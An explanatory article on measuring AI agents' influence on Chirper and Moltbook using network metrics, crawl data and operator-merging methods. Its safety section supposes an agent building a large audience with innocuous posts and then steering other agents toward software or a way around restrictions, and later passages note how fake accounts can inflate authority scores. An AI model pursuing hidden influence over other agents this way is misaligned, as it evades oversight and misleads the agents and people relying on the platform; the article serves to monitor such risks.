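# Measuring the influence of AI agents over time with network metrics

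## Agent networks and why their influence is measured

An AI agent is a program with its own account on an online platform, where it can post, comment, vote or follow other accounts. Usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes its text and chooses its actions. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that set it up and can steer it. When many agents share a platform, they respond to one another, and the platform records each response. Researchers can represent these records as a network and use it to study which agents have become prominent, how fast and, with more difficulty, why.

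The vocabulary comes from social network analysis, which sociologists developed for groups of people. Each account is a node, and a recorded link from one account to another is a tie. Ties have a direction, so if agent B follows agent A, the tie runs from B to A. An agent's in-degree is the number of distinct agents with a tie pointing to it. If the ties are follows, in-degree is the follower count. Other actions can also serve as ties. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) drew a tie from each commenter to the post's author, and from each agent that replied to a comment to the comment's author.

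### The networks researchers have studied

Chirper, which opened in April 2023, looks much like X, except that a language model runs every account. A person writes a short description of a character, and the platform's software then takes over. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) describes how the software repeatedly prompts each agent to choose an action from a list that includes posting, searching the web, looking up trending posts, liking, replying, and following or unfollowing another agent. An agent can follow another without being followed back. Each agent has a memory of its past posts and actions.

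Chirper had over 45,000 accounts within about three months, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). Later counts depend on how the data are filtered. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) starts from roughly 70,000 agents and more than 140 million posts over one year. Hashemi and Macy collected only English posts over nearly the same period and worked with 32,000 agents and 7 million posts.

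Moltbook, which is modeled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents write posts in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts and on other comments, and vote them up or down. Votes determine a post's score, which the feed can use to rank it, and contribute to its author's karma, a running reputation score. Agents can also subscribe to submolts and follow each other, and humans can watch. The programmer Simon Willison described on his blog how agents joined at launch. A person sent their agent a link to a file of instructions, the agent signed itself up, and the person proved ownership with a tweet.

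From then on, the operator's own software sends posts and votes to the site through a programming interface. Each Moltbook operator chooses the model and the instructions, whereas one company runs all the agents on Chirper.

Moltbook's size depends on what is counted. Li, Ma and colleagues report 2.6 million registered agents on 12 February. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected the site's public data from its creation to 6 October. They found 184,909 agents that had ever posted or commented, with 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments between them. Activity peaked almost immediately at about 124,000 active agents a week, then fell more than tenfold. By October, about 10,000 new posts still appeared each day, but only a few tens of agents a day were taking part for the first time.

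Meta has also bought the site, in a deal that Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported on 10 March. The Decoder's *meta acquires moltbook the reddit style platform built for ai agents* quoted a Meta executive interested in a registry of verified agents tied to human owners, and added that existing customers could keep using the site "temporarily". It was still running at the start of October, when the Brazilian magazine Exame sampled it for *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). The site then showed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 had a verified link to a person. Ten accounts had written 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the viral phase. The sample covers four fixed times of day, so the exact share is uncertain, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such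 a large increase. These shares only measure who posts, and accounts that write half the posts may not get half the replies.

Laboratory networks are far smaller. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists Generative Agents, a simulated town with 25 characters, and Project Sid, with about 1,000 agents. But experimenters can decide what each agent sees and what its instructions are, and they can rerun the same society from the start, which nobody can do with Moltbook.

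### Why a safety researcher would track influence

Many safety tests of a language model take place inside one conversation, in which an evaluator sends a prompt and grades the reply. A single transcript would not show the influence that an agent builds up on a platform over months. For example, an agent might gain several thousand followers in six months with posts that no grader would object to, until its posts reached a large share of the other agents on the site. If it then recommended a piece of software or a way around some restriction, many of them might act on it.

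The value of such an audience depends on how readily agents follow what they read, and some evidence suggests they do so very readily. In June 2026, thousands of agents taking a timed test began leaving notes for each other on a small public wiki. Each agent existed for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reconstructed what every agent could have seen before it wrote. The chance that an agent adopted a given name or phrase was close to that option's share of what the agent could see. When the page an agent was on favoured one form and the recent feed favoured another, the agent followed the page 72% of the time. Whoever writes on a page first can therefore set the convention for later arrivals without changing their models or prompts. According to the paper, none of this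 can be seen by looking at one agent at a time.

The same pattern appeared more slowly on Chirper. Hashemi and Macy found that the similarity between connected agents' posts grew about sixfold over a year of connection, including among 4,805 agents that started without a character description. They call this consistent with social influence, and that caution seems right, since two connected agents could also become more similar because both were reading the same trending posts.

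By contrast, Li, Li and Zhou found that in Moltbook's first weeks, agents barely changed what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they interacted with, and no account held a leading position for long. Their paper is dated 19 February, less than a month after the site opened, so it can't show what happens over half a year. It does show that the size of an agent's audience, which a follower count measures, is separate from the agent's influence over that audience.

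The Moltbook study by De Marzo and colleagues also raises the concern that misinformation might spread to the whole population through hubs, the nodes with far more ties than most. In a scale-free network, where tie counts follow a power law, theory predicts that hubs can allow even a weakly contagious message to persist and reach everyone. This argument is sound for an idealised network, but the study's main text fits distributions to comments per post and submolt sizes, and over the full eight months a pure power law was not the best fit even for the comments. The ties between agents would have to be measured separately to know whether they follow a power law.

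### Heavy tails, the Gini coefficient and null models

A distribution has a heavy tail when a few values are far larger than the typical one. Comments on Moltbook are distributed this way. The 0.49% of posts with at least 100 comments each hold roughly 62% of all comments. Spam explains some of this concentration. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with repetitive text. These posts were under 1% of the total but carried about half of the stored comments. The researchers removed them before fitting any curve, and the tail was still heavy. On Chirper, Hashemi and Macy also found heavy tails in the follow network, with unusually many agents that had about 10 to 25 ties.

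The Gini coefficient turns inequality into one number, from 0 when every agent has the same in-degree to nearly 1 when one agent has everything. Take five agents, A to E. B, C, D and E all follow A; A follows B; and B follows C. The in-degrees are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.2. To get the Gini coefficient, compare every agent with every agent, average the gaps, and divide by twice the mean:

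G = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (2n² x̄)

Here xᵢ is the in-degree of agent i, n the number of agents and x̄ the mean in-degree. The differences in in-degree between the two agents in each of the ten pairs add up to 18, or 36 when each pair counts in both directions. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 1.2 = 60, so G = 36/60 = 0.6.

Adding five accounts that follow nobody and have no followers raises G to 0.8, even though nothing has changed among the original five. The choice of which accounts to include can therefore change the result a great deal on a site with 2.92 million registered accounts, of which fewer than 200,000 ever wrote anything. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.863 for Moltbook, higher than for any of five human networks, among them Reddit and a company's email. That study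 let a single tie join several agents at once, so its figure is not directly comparable with one for followers. A narrower comparison in the same paper, on a cleaned set of agents, gives 0.78 for Moltbook and 0.37 for face-to-face contacts at a conference, though a website and a conference differ in more than the kind of participant.

A high Gini coefficient does not show what caused the inequality. To investigate the cause, researchers use a null model, which leaves out the cause under study to see what would have appeared without it. In the five-agent example, each agent can follow four others, so there are 20 possible ties. If six ties are placed at random, some agent ends up with all four possible followers in only about 1.5% of cases, so chance placement is a poor explanation of A's position. This does not show that A wanted followers, because random placement also leaves out other possible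 causes, such as whether A joined first, whether its posts were good, and whether C followed A because B already had. Comparing a network with a null model can rule out only the explanations that the model contains.

The wiki study uses a more demanding null model. Its simulated newcomers opened a new page 26% of the time and otherwise chose at random from the last 100 lines in the list of recent edits, without regard to a page's quality or popularity. In the simulation, 0.5% of pages drew 40 or more agents, compared with 0.7% in the real record. Each edit put a page back at the top of the list, where the next newcomer was likely to see it, and that was enough to produce a heavy tail. The crowding on a few pages is therefore no evidence that the real agents cared about quality, although the match doesn't prove they were indifferent to it.

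### Rival explanations for a prominent agent

An account on Moltbook with ten thousand followers may have sought them by posting whatever drew votes or by flattering popular accounts. It may also have gained them because other agents keep coming back for its answers, because it joined early, or by luck. Its operator or the company that runs the platform may have promoted it. Several of these causes can apply at once, and the follower count alone doesn't show which.

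Of these explanations for an agent's influence, safety researchers fear only the first most, and the others are common. Timing alone could explain much of an agent's influence on Moltbook, since an agent that posted in the first weeks had an audience of over 100,000 and one that joined in September had a small fraction of that. Early followers may also attract later ones, which network scientists call preferential attachment. Luck may also play a part. On the wiki, the parts agents used to build their usernames went in and out of fashion from day to day, and De Marzo and colleagues found nothing that distinguished the popular ones except that somebody had used them first.

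Platform promotion is easiest to see in Moltbook's communities, called submolts. Every new agent joins five submolts by default, and the Moltbook study left those five out of its fits because their built-in visibility set them apart from the rest. An account that the site showed to every newcomer would have the same advantage.

Operators matter at least as much. They can set an agent's goals, subjects and posting frequency. Exame found three accounts that posted very regularly, about every three minutes, although the public limit was one post every 30 minutes. Such regularity is a strong sign of a scheduler. One of the accounts had written about a tenth of all the sampled posts from June to September. The magazine could not establish whether these accounts had permission or the limit had lapsed. Either way, their exposure, meaning how long and to how many others they had been visible, was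 far greater than an agent that kept to the 30-minute limit could get.

Outsiders can seldom check any of this by examining the agent itself. Researchers generally don't know the language model, prompt, memory or tools behind a Moltbook account, a limitation that *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) acknowledges in its own data. Two agents may write the same posts and gain followers at the same rate even if an operator told one to collect as many followers as it can and the other seeks approval because of how a company trained its model.

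## Turning platform records into a network

Outsiders can't inspect most agents on Moltbook, but they can download records of what the agents did. The site's programming interface lists posts and comments, each with an author, a time and a submolt. To turn these records into a network, a researcher chooses which accounts to include, which actions count as ties, how much weight each tie gets and what period the network covers.

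These choices can matter more than the data. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) builds two networks from a single crawl, or automated download, of Moltbook's public records. The crawl covered the site's first twelve days, 28 January to 8 February 2026, and collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments by 15,083 accounts. In the co-posting network, a tie joins two agents that have posted in the same submolt. In the comment network, a tie runs from an agent that comments on a post to the post's author. The co-posting network has about 32 million ties, and the comment network has 109,032.

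The two networks also include different accounts. The co-posting network contains the 10,191 agents that had posted. The comment network contains 14,067 agents because it adds those that only commented and leaves out those that neither made nor received a comment.

The ties also differ as evidence of influence. Two agents that each posted a greeting in the same submolt get a co-posting tie even if neither read the other's post, and the tie has no direction, so it can't show who influenced whom. A comment is better evidence because it responds to a particular post, though the response may lack substance. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34.1% of messages in the site's first three and a half days were exact duplicates.

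A follow network would come closest to showing an agent's audience, but outsiders couldn't build one for Moltbook. According to Holtz, the interface showed each agent's follower count but not who the followers were. Researchers could compare the counts but couldn't see whether the same few accounts followed every prominent agent.

### One huge forum and three weightings

Price and colleagues attribute the density of the co-posting network to m/general, the site's catch-all submolt. A submolt where k agents have posted produces k(k − 1)/2 ties, so one with 8,000 authors would produce 31,996,000, almost exactly the number in the whole network. One large submolt can therefore link 62% of all possible pairs of agents, although most of them have nothing else in common.

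Price and colleagues compared three ways to weight these ties. The simplest adds 1 for every submolt that two agents share, whatever its size. The second adds 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of authors in the submolt, so each author's ties from that submolt add up to 1. The third adds 2/(k(k − 1)), so all the ties from one submolt add up to 1. The table applies each rule to a submolt with five authors and to one with 8,000.

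| Weight added per shared submolt | Each tie, 5 authors | All ties, 5 authors | Each tie, 8,000 authors | All ties, 8,000 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 31,996,000 |
| 1/(k − 1) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.000125 | 4,000 |
| 2/(k(k − 1)) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00000003 | 1 |

Price and colleagues used the middle rule because they judged that the last one shrinks weights so much that it hides the agents that share several submolts. The middle rule makes sense for measuring how closely two agents are connected, since meeting in a group of five is better evidence of a connection than posting in a crowd of 8,000. However, the large submolt still carries 1,600 times as much total weight as the small one, and the rule has no effect on measures that count ties without adding up their weights.

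Leaving out the large submolts has a much greater effect. When Price and colleagues excluded every submolt with more than 100 members, 804 agents and 3,368 ties remained. More than nine in ten agents disappeared, because 88.3% of them had posted in only one submolt. The remaining network describes small groups well but gives little information about who is prominent across the site.

Comment ties need a weight too. Price and colleagues used the number of comments, so an agent that comments 50 times on another's posts creates one tie with a weight of 50. This weight is useful for measuring attention, but a single persistent account can make an author look popular. In-degree avoids this by counting each commenter once.

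### Daily and cumulative networks

A cumulative network keeps every tie that ever formed, so it favours early arrivals and includes accounts that have long been inactive. In the twelve-day crawl, 59.2% of accounts were active for less than an hour, yet their comments still count in full on the last day.

A daily network drops them but is noisier. The number of accounts in Price and colleagues' daily comment networks ranged from 609 to 5,780, so an in-degree of 50 would be more remarkable on some days than on others. To compare days, a researcher can divide in-degree by the number of other agents active that day. Daily networks also show changes that a cumulative network blurs. Comments on posts in m/usdc, where agents were submitting hackathon entries, went from none before 4 February to a median of 3.19% of each day's comments afterwards.

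The window also affects reciprocity, the share of ties that are returned. In the earlier five-agent example, A has four followers but follows back only B, so two of the six ties are returned and reciprocity is 33%. In a daily network, a reply that comes after midnight doesn't count as returning the tie. Price and colleagues found daily reciprocity between 0.05% and 1.42%, while cumulative reciprocity rose from 0.83% before 4 February to 0.95% by the end.

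### Why reciprocity figures disagree

On Chirper, 42.8% of follow ties are mutual, a rate Hashemi and Macy describe as similar to that of human networks. They rebuilt the network twice, once with only mutual follows and once ignoring the direction of follows. The unusual cluster of agents with 10 to 25 ties appeared in every version, so it doesn't depend on how they defined a tie.

Ties are easier to return on Chirper than on Moltbook, so the contrast with Moltbook's 0.95% doesn't show that Chirper's agents are far more sociable. Following back takes one action, and Chirper's software repeatedly offers agents that choice. On Moltbook, an agent can return a comment tie only if there is a post by the commenter to respond to. Of the 8,923 accounts that commented in Price and colleagues' crawl, 4,891 had no posts in it.

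Figures for Moltbook alone also differ widely. Li (2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*) and Ayan (2026, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*) drew ties from commenters to post authors, as Price and colleagues did. Holtz also counted replies to comments.

| Study | What makes a tie | Period | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and Macy (Chirper) | Follow | April 2023 to May 2024 | 42.8% |
| Holtz | Comment on a post, or reply to a comment | 27 to 31 January 2026 | 19.7% |
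| Ayan | Comment on a post | 27 January to 29 March 2026 | 2.69% |
| Li | Comment on a post | 27 January to 5 February 2026 | 1.09% |
| Price and colleagues | Comment on a post | 28 January to 8 February 2026 | 0.95% |

The definition of a tie probably explains much of the gap. If B comments on A's post and A answers underneath, Holtz's network gains a tie in each direction, while the others gain only the one from B to A. Holtz's totals imply roughly 8,000 replies to comments and 6,900 pairs of agents with ties both ways. If most of those replies were authors answering their commenters, they would account for most of the reciprocity. Recalculating Holtz's figure from comments on posts alone would show how much of the gap comes from the definition.

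The difference in dates seems less important. Ayan calculated reciprocity week by week and found it close to 2.7% throughout.

Missing records can also lower measured reciprocity. If a crawl catches each tie independently with probability p, a recorded tie looks reciprocated only when the crawl also catches the return tie, so measured reciprocity is p times the true value. Price and colleagues' crawl has 3,040 comments for 30 January, while Holtz counted about 57,600 for the same day. If the crawl caught only 5% of ties, a true reciprocity of 20% would appear as 1%. Li's crawl was also sparse, with 405,707 comments up to 5 February, a day on which Ayan counted 4.4 million.

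Real losses aren't random, so the formula is only a guide. Still, Ayan estimated that the larger data set held 78.8% of all comments, and random losses on that scale would reduce 20% only to about 16%, not to 2.69%.

### What a crawl leaves out

Some gaps come from the interface. It returned at most 100 comments per post to Price and colleagues, and often repeated the same comments when they requested later ones. A post with comments from 5,000 different agents could therefore add no more than 100 to its author's in-degree. The cap most affects the most discussed authors, who matter most in a study of influence. However, it may exclude fewer distinct commenters than comments. Ayan found that 0.16% of posts held 52.8% of all comments, and that a few bots posting short, formulaic replies dominated those threads.

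Price and colleagues also couldn't see who cast upvotes, only how many each post had, so these counts can measure an author's total approval but can't form ties. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) does list upvotes as ties from an agent to a post or comment in its 30-day data set. But if each of the 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments has one tie to its author, only about 3,000 of the 162,024 ties are left for upvotes, replies and sightings in feeds combined.

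Agents that read without posting or commenting leave no trace in these crawls, even if what they read changes what they do elsewhere. Deleted or unreadable author names can instead create an agent that doesn't exist. Price and colleagues' software labelled such authors "unknown". Sixteen posts under that label had a total of 2,035,507 upvotes, so counting it as one account would have created a spurious star. Price and colleagues left the label out of both networks.

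Token posts distort the network in a different way. Ayan found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts were transactions, mostly short strings of code that claim cryptocurrency tokens under a scheme called MBC-20. A separate website reads these posts and credits the tokens to the agents that made them, so the posts need no replies. Ayan identified transactions by looking for MBC-20 code, commands that launch new tokens, and posts that register a wallet. Of the agents that had posted, 109,959 had made only token posts, 56,417 had made only ordinary posts, and 6,362 had made both.

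How much token posts affect the network depends on what counts as a tie. Token posts made up 66% of posts in m/general, so a co-posting network would connect large numbers of minting accounts to every agent that went there to talk. A comment network is less affected, because 83.7% of comments were on ordinary posts. Ayan argues that removing token posts also makes the low reciprocity much less extreme, but reports no before-and-after figures. The small share of comments on token posts suggests that the change in reciprocity would be modest.

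### Who is behind the accounts

The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open. Li reports that Wiz found roughly 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or about 88 agents per account. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed system let people post as any agent, so some posts may not come from the agent named on them.

The 88-to-1 ratio is based on registrations, but most registered agents never appear in a network of posts and comments. Li's crawl contains 22,020 agents that had posted or commented, and Li identified 18,651 X accounts as their owners, or fewer than 1.2 agents per account. The real number of operators could be lower, since one person can open several X accounts and 31% of the owner accounts had no followers.

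Li also tried to distinguish agents that posted on their own from those prompted by a person. OpenClaw, the software that runs many Moltbook agents, wakes an agent on a schedule, and Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals and that human prompting would make them less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap, and treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5 and 36.8% scored above 1. The other 14,213 agents had posted too little to classify.

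Independent signs agreed with this only weakly. The share of agents whose owner had no X followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular posters to 28.5% among the least regular. Each agent also had a score, based on a language model's ratings, for promotional language and similar signs of human involvement, and timing explained only about 3% of the variation in that score.

The test can also fail for ordinary reasons. A person's scheduling script looks autonomous, as would the accounts in Exame's sample that posted every three minutes. An autonomous agent can look irregular because it decides whether to post each time it wakes. If it posts at random one time in ten, its coefficient is √0.9, or about 0.95, which is almost in the human range.

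Li also draws evidence from a security shutdown on 31 January, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the shutdown itself makes timing irregular. For example, an agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 1.5. Li doesn't mention excluding the long gap.

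The dates conflict as well. Li puts the restart on 3 February but says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, which would have ended it on 2 February. Price and colleagues' crawl has no comments for 1 February and its highest daily total, 41,518, for 2 February. If the site returned on 2 February, Li's six-hour window started a day late. Li wrote the paper in under two weeks, relying heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. The timing test may be useful for choosing accounts to examine, but it isn't reliable enough to estimate how much of Moltbook was autonomous.

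### Merging accounts that belong to one operator

When one operator runs several accounts, their ties to each other can look like support from strangers. Suppose A's operator also runs D and E in the five-agent network. Merging the three accounts turns the ties from D and E into ties from A to itself, which a researcher would normally drop. A's in-degree then falls from 4 to 2 and the Gini coefficient from 0.6 to 0.17, while reciprocity rises from 33% to 50%. If D and E instead share an operator unconnected to A, merging them lowers A's in-degree only to 3. Operators can also inflate ratings with fake accounts.

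A shared owner account is the best public reason to merge two agents, but it misses operators who use several accounts. Behaviour can supply more evidence in those cases. Li found four accounts that had written 32.4% of all comments in the crawl. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of their comments with readable timestamps fell on a single day. Li concludes that one person ran all four. Fast replies alone wouldn't show this, since Holtz found that half of the posts that drew comments got their first within 24 seconds. The single-day burst makes Li's conclusion much more likely, but it is still an inference.

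Mukherjee and colleagues use a rule to connect agents based on this kind of evidence. They look for posts or comments that at least k different agents act on within a chosen number of minutes, soon after the post or comment appeared. They then connect every pair of agents that acted together and give the connection more weight each time it happens again. Agents that watch the same list of new posts could also act together repeatedly, so a strong connection is a reason to check for a shared operator but is not enough on its own to merge accounts.

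Similar names are even weaker evidence that agents share an operator. Li grouped agents whose names matched after removing numbers and endings such as "bot", which put 6,823 agents (31%) into 1,448 groups. One of the largest groups, with 125 agents, had the base name "Gpt", which many unrelated operators could have chosen.

A cautious study would calculate its results with no merging, then with accounts merged by owner, and then with accounts that repeatedly coordinate merged as well. An agent that stays prominent in all three versions probably doesn't owe its position to its operator's other accounts. Merging is less suitable for studying how agents behave, since two agents with one operator may run different models or instructions. Such studies would do better to keep them separate and treat their results as related.

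### Records that make a study repeatable

Mukherjee and colleagues' design is a good starting point. They give every account, post and comment a permanent identifier, so repeated downloads don't create duplicates, and they record when each action happened. They also store when the crawler first and last saw each item, which helps distinguish posts that disappeared from posts that an earlier crawl missed. They keep and label deleted items and items the site marked as spam. They also keep the X account linked to each agent where it is public.

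They also save snapshots of the site's feeds, recording which posts appeared, where and when. These can't show which agents read a post, but they give some idea of its exposure, which a list of comments can't. The snapshots need to be frequent because they miss any post that enters and leaves a feed between one snapshot and the next.

Researchers also need to log the requests they sent, the sort order, the comment cap, any failed downloads and the site's own totals. When Price and colleagues requested comments, they received none for 1,006 of the 18,553 posts that the site listed as having them. Ayan could estimate coverage only because the site reported its total posts and comments at the end of the crawl.

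The study should keep the identifier of the comment each reply answers, so that others can construct ties either as Holtz does or as Price and colleagues do. It should publish its token filter and list of merged accounts alongside the original records, because a later researcher who disagrees with a filter or a merge can't undo it from the cleaned network alone.

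## Follower counts and centrality scores

Once researchers have a list of ties, they can give each agent a centrality score, which measures how prominent its position is. The simplest is in-degree, which counts an agent's followers or commenters. Other scores also depend on who an agent's followers are, or on whether the agent links others that have no direct tie. Because Moltbook doesn't publish follower lists, researchers have mostly scored its agents on comments.

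A small network with different ties from the earlier one shows how much the scores can disagree. In it, B, C and D follow A, A follows E, and E follows B.

| Agent | In-degree | PageRank | Authority (HITS) | Hub (HITS) | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.332 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.295 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0.312 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

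A ranks highest on every score except the hub score. E has only one follower and an authority score of zero, but its PageRank is close to A's.

### In-degree

To compare in-degree across networks of different sizes, researchers divide it by the number of other agents:

C_in(i) = kᵢ / (n − 1)

Here kᵢ is the in-degree of agent i and n is the number of agents. Agent A has three of four possible followers, so its score is 0.75.

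In-degree counts every follower equally. B and E both have an in-degree of 1, although the most popular agent in the network follows E and only E follows B. If three idle accounts followed C, C would have the same in-degree as A.

In-degree, the number of different agents who commented on an account's posts, is still harder to inflate than a raw count of comments. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million Moltbook comments and calculated both figures for 39,924 accounts. The median account had received 8 comments from 6 different agents, but the average was 37.4 comments from 14.4 agents because some accounts drew many comments from the same agents. The highest in-degree was 1,031, and the highest number of comments received was 4,320.

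Very active commenters still affect in-degree, though. One account in that data set had written 120,969 comments. An account like this can add 1 to the in-degree of thousands of authors, which matters much more to an author with six commenters than to one with 1,000.

### PageRank

PageRank, devised to rank web pages, gives more weight to ties from prominent agents. An agent's score depends on the scores of its followers, which depend on their own followers' scores:

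PR(i) = (1 − d)/n + d × Σⱼ PR(j)/outⱼ

The sum runs over every agent j with a tie to i, and outⱼ is the number of agents that j has ties to. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. PageRank is the share of time that a hypothetical reader moving from agent to agent would spend with each one. At each step, the reader has an 85% chance of going to one of the agents that the current agent follows and a 15% chance of jumping to an agent picked at random. If the current agent follows nobody, the reader always jumps.

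In the example, every agent starts with 0.15/5 = 0.03. C and D have no followers, so their scores stay at 0.03. B, C and D follow only A, so each passes 85% of its score to A, which gives A 0.03 + 0.85 × (0.295 + 0.03 + 0.03) = 0.332. A follows only E, so E gets 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.332 = 0.312.

E's high score depends on A following nobody else. If A also followed C, E's PageRank would drop from 0.312 to 0.194, even though E would still have the same follower. This weighting makes some sense for follow ties, because an account that follows only one agent sees that agent's posts and few others. It makes less sense for comments, because an account that left a single comment passes all its weight to one author, while an account that replied to 50 authors divides its weight among them. In the Moltbook crawl by Price and colleagues, 46.3% of accounts posted or commented exactly once.

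PageRank gives fake accounts little weight, but not zero. An account that has no followers and follows only one agent adds 0.85 × 0.15/n to that agent's score. The average PageRank is 1/n, so eight such accounts add about as much as an average agent's whole score.

### HITS

HITS, short for Hyperlink-Induced Topic Search, gives each agent two scores. A good authority attracts ties from good hubs, and a good hub has ties to good authorities. In a comment network, an authority is an author whose posts draw comments from hubs, and a hub is an agent that comments on the posts of authorities:

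authority(i) = Σⱼ hub(j), over agents j with a tie to i

hub(i) = Σⱼ authority(j), over agents j that i has a tie to

Both scores start at 1 for every agent. A computer applies the first formula and then the second, rescales each set of scores to add up to 1, and repeats until the scores stop changing.

In the example, A gets three hub points in the first round, and B and E get one each. B, C and D all follow A, so they become the best hubs, and A gains more from them in the next round. The ratio of A's authority to E's goes from 3 to 9 to 27 and keeps tripling, until A has all the authority. A follows E, but A is a poor hub because it follows nobody else, so its follow ends up giving E no authority.

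This makes authority scores sensitive to small changes. If C, which has no followers, also followed E, E's authority would rise from 0 to 0.382, while its PageRank would rise only from 0.312 to 0.317. C has this effect because it already follows A. Someone could therefore raise an agent's authority by creating accounts that follow both the established authorities and that agent.

### Betweenness

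Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others:

C_B(v) = Σ σ_st(v) / σ_st

For each ordered pair of other agents s and t, σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ_st(v) is the number of those that go through v. In the example, A lies on five such paths: B to E, C to E, C to B, D to E and D to B. Dividing five by the 12 ordered pairs of other agents gives A a normalised score of 0.417.

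A single tie can completely change an agent's betweenness. If A also followed B directly, all three shortest paths through E would bypass it, and E's betweenness would fall from 3 to 0. So if a crawl missed a real tie from A to B, E would wrongly look like an important link between other agents.

The measure also assumes that information takes the shortest route and that each agent along the way passes it on. If B comments on A's post and A comments on E's, there is a path from B to E, but B learns nothing about E's post unless A repeats some of it.

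### Moltbook's most central agents

Price and colleagues calculated PageRank and HITS on their comment network of 14,067 agents. The agent eudaemon_0 had the highest PageRank. It received comments from 423 agents and commented on the posts of 401. Senator_Tommy ranked second, with comments from 288 agents, but commented on the posts of only 12.

Senator_Tommy had the highest authority score, 0.046 against 0.007 for eudaemon_0, although eudaemon_0 had more commenters. The most likely explanation is repeat commenting. When ties are weighted by comment count, a hub passes on more authority to an author by commenting repeatedly on their posts. KirillBorovkov, the leading hub, held 24% of the network's total hub score, so an author could gain a lot of authority from that account alone. Recalculating HITS with every tie counted once would show how much of Senator_Tommy's lead came from repeat comments.

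The 20 best authorities and the 20 best hubs did not overlap, which Price and colleagues take as confirmation that the two roles are separate. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated lists of 20 from 14,067 agents would almost never overlap. Much of the separation among ordinary accounts also follows from how the roles are defined. In the crawl, 73% of active accounts had either only posted, so they couldn't be hubs, or only commented, so they couldn't be authorities.

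The separation also depends on how complete the data are and whether replies count. EnronEnjoyer and WinWard are among the top 20 hubs in that study. Li, Li and Zhou used a larger data set and counted replies as well as comments on posts, and there the same two accounts also ranked seventh and ninth for comments received. The difference is even bigger for FiverrClawOfficial, which wrote 2,480 comments but no posts in Price and colleagues' crawl, so its in-degree there was zero. Li, Li and Zhou ranked it second for comments received over the same period.

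PageRank and in-degree had a correlation of 0.798 in Price and colleagues' network, so in-degree accounts for about 64% of the variation in PageRank. They conclude from this that the number of commenters is the main driver of influence on the site. But PageRank is calculated from an agent's incoming ties, so the two measures would correlate even if no agent ever changed another's behaviour.

Li, Ma and colleagues also ranked Moltbook's agents by PageRank. They too put eudaemon_0 first, but the two lists differ from second place on:

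| PageRank | Price and colleagues | Li, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | eudaemon_0 | eudaemon_0 |
| 2 | Senator_Tommy | MoltReg |
| 3 | MizukiAI | Dominus |
| 4 | Pepper_Ghost | DuckBot |
| 5 | saltflat | Ronin |

Only three agents appear in both top tens, and the other seven in Li, Ma and colleagues' top ten aren't in Price and colleagues' top 20. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Li, Ma and colleagues used data up to 4 February, kept only posts in English and counted replies. Price and colleagues continued to 8 February and kept all languages, but their crawl had well under half as many comments. They also divided a commenter's weight in proportion to how many comments each author received, whereas Li, Ma and colleagues' formula divides it equally among authors.

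Replies probably matter a good deal. Senator_Tommy's incoming ties rise from 288 to 643 between the two studies, but its outgoing ties rise from 12 to 300. A larger data set alone should have raised both by similar proportions. The jump in outgoing ties would make sense if Senator_Tommy seldom commented on other agents' posts but often answered comments on its own posts.

MizukiAI's third place shows how an agent can become central without saying anything new. A post titled "Help my dream come true - uwu queen", which Price and colleagues link to this persona, appears 413 times in their crawl. They consider the repetition consistent with a spam campaign or coordinated engagement. PageRank doesn't take the content of posts into account, so comments on hundreds of copies of the same post still raise an agent's score.

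In Li, Ma and colleagues' network, yet another agent had the highest betweenness: FinallyOffline, an account that describes itself as a cultural publication. It had ties to 16,766 agents, or 76% of the network, but judging from the published totals, only 113 agents had commented on its posts or replied to it. Betweenness correlated more strongly with the number of outgoing ties (0.875) than with the number of incoming ties (0.410). An agent that comments almost everywhere creates short paths between accounts that otherwise have little connection, whether or not anyone pays attention to it.

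Sodano and colleagues also found that the comment network was especially vulnerable to the removal of agents with many outgoing ties. This supports the view that these agents hold the network together, but doesn't show that they have influence.

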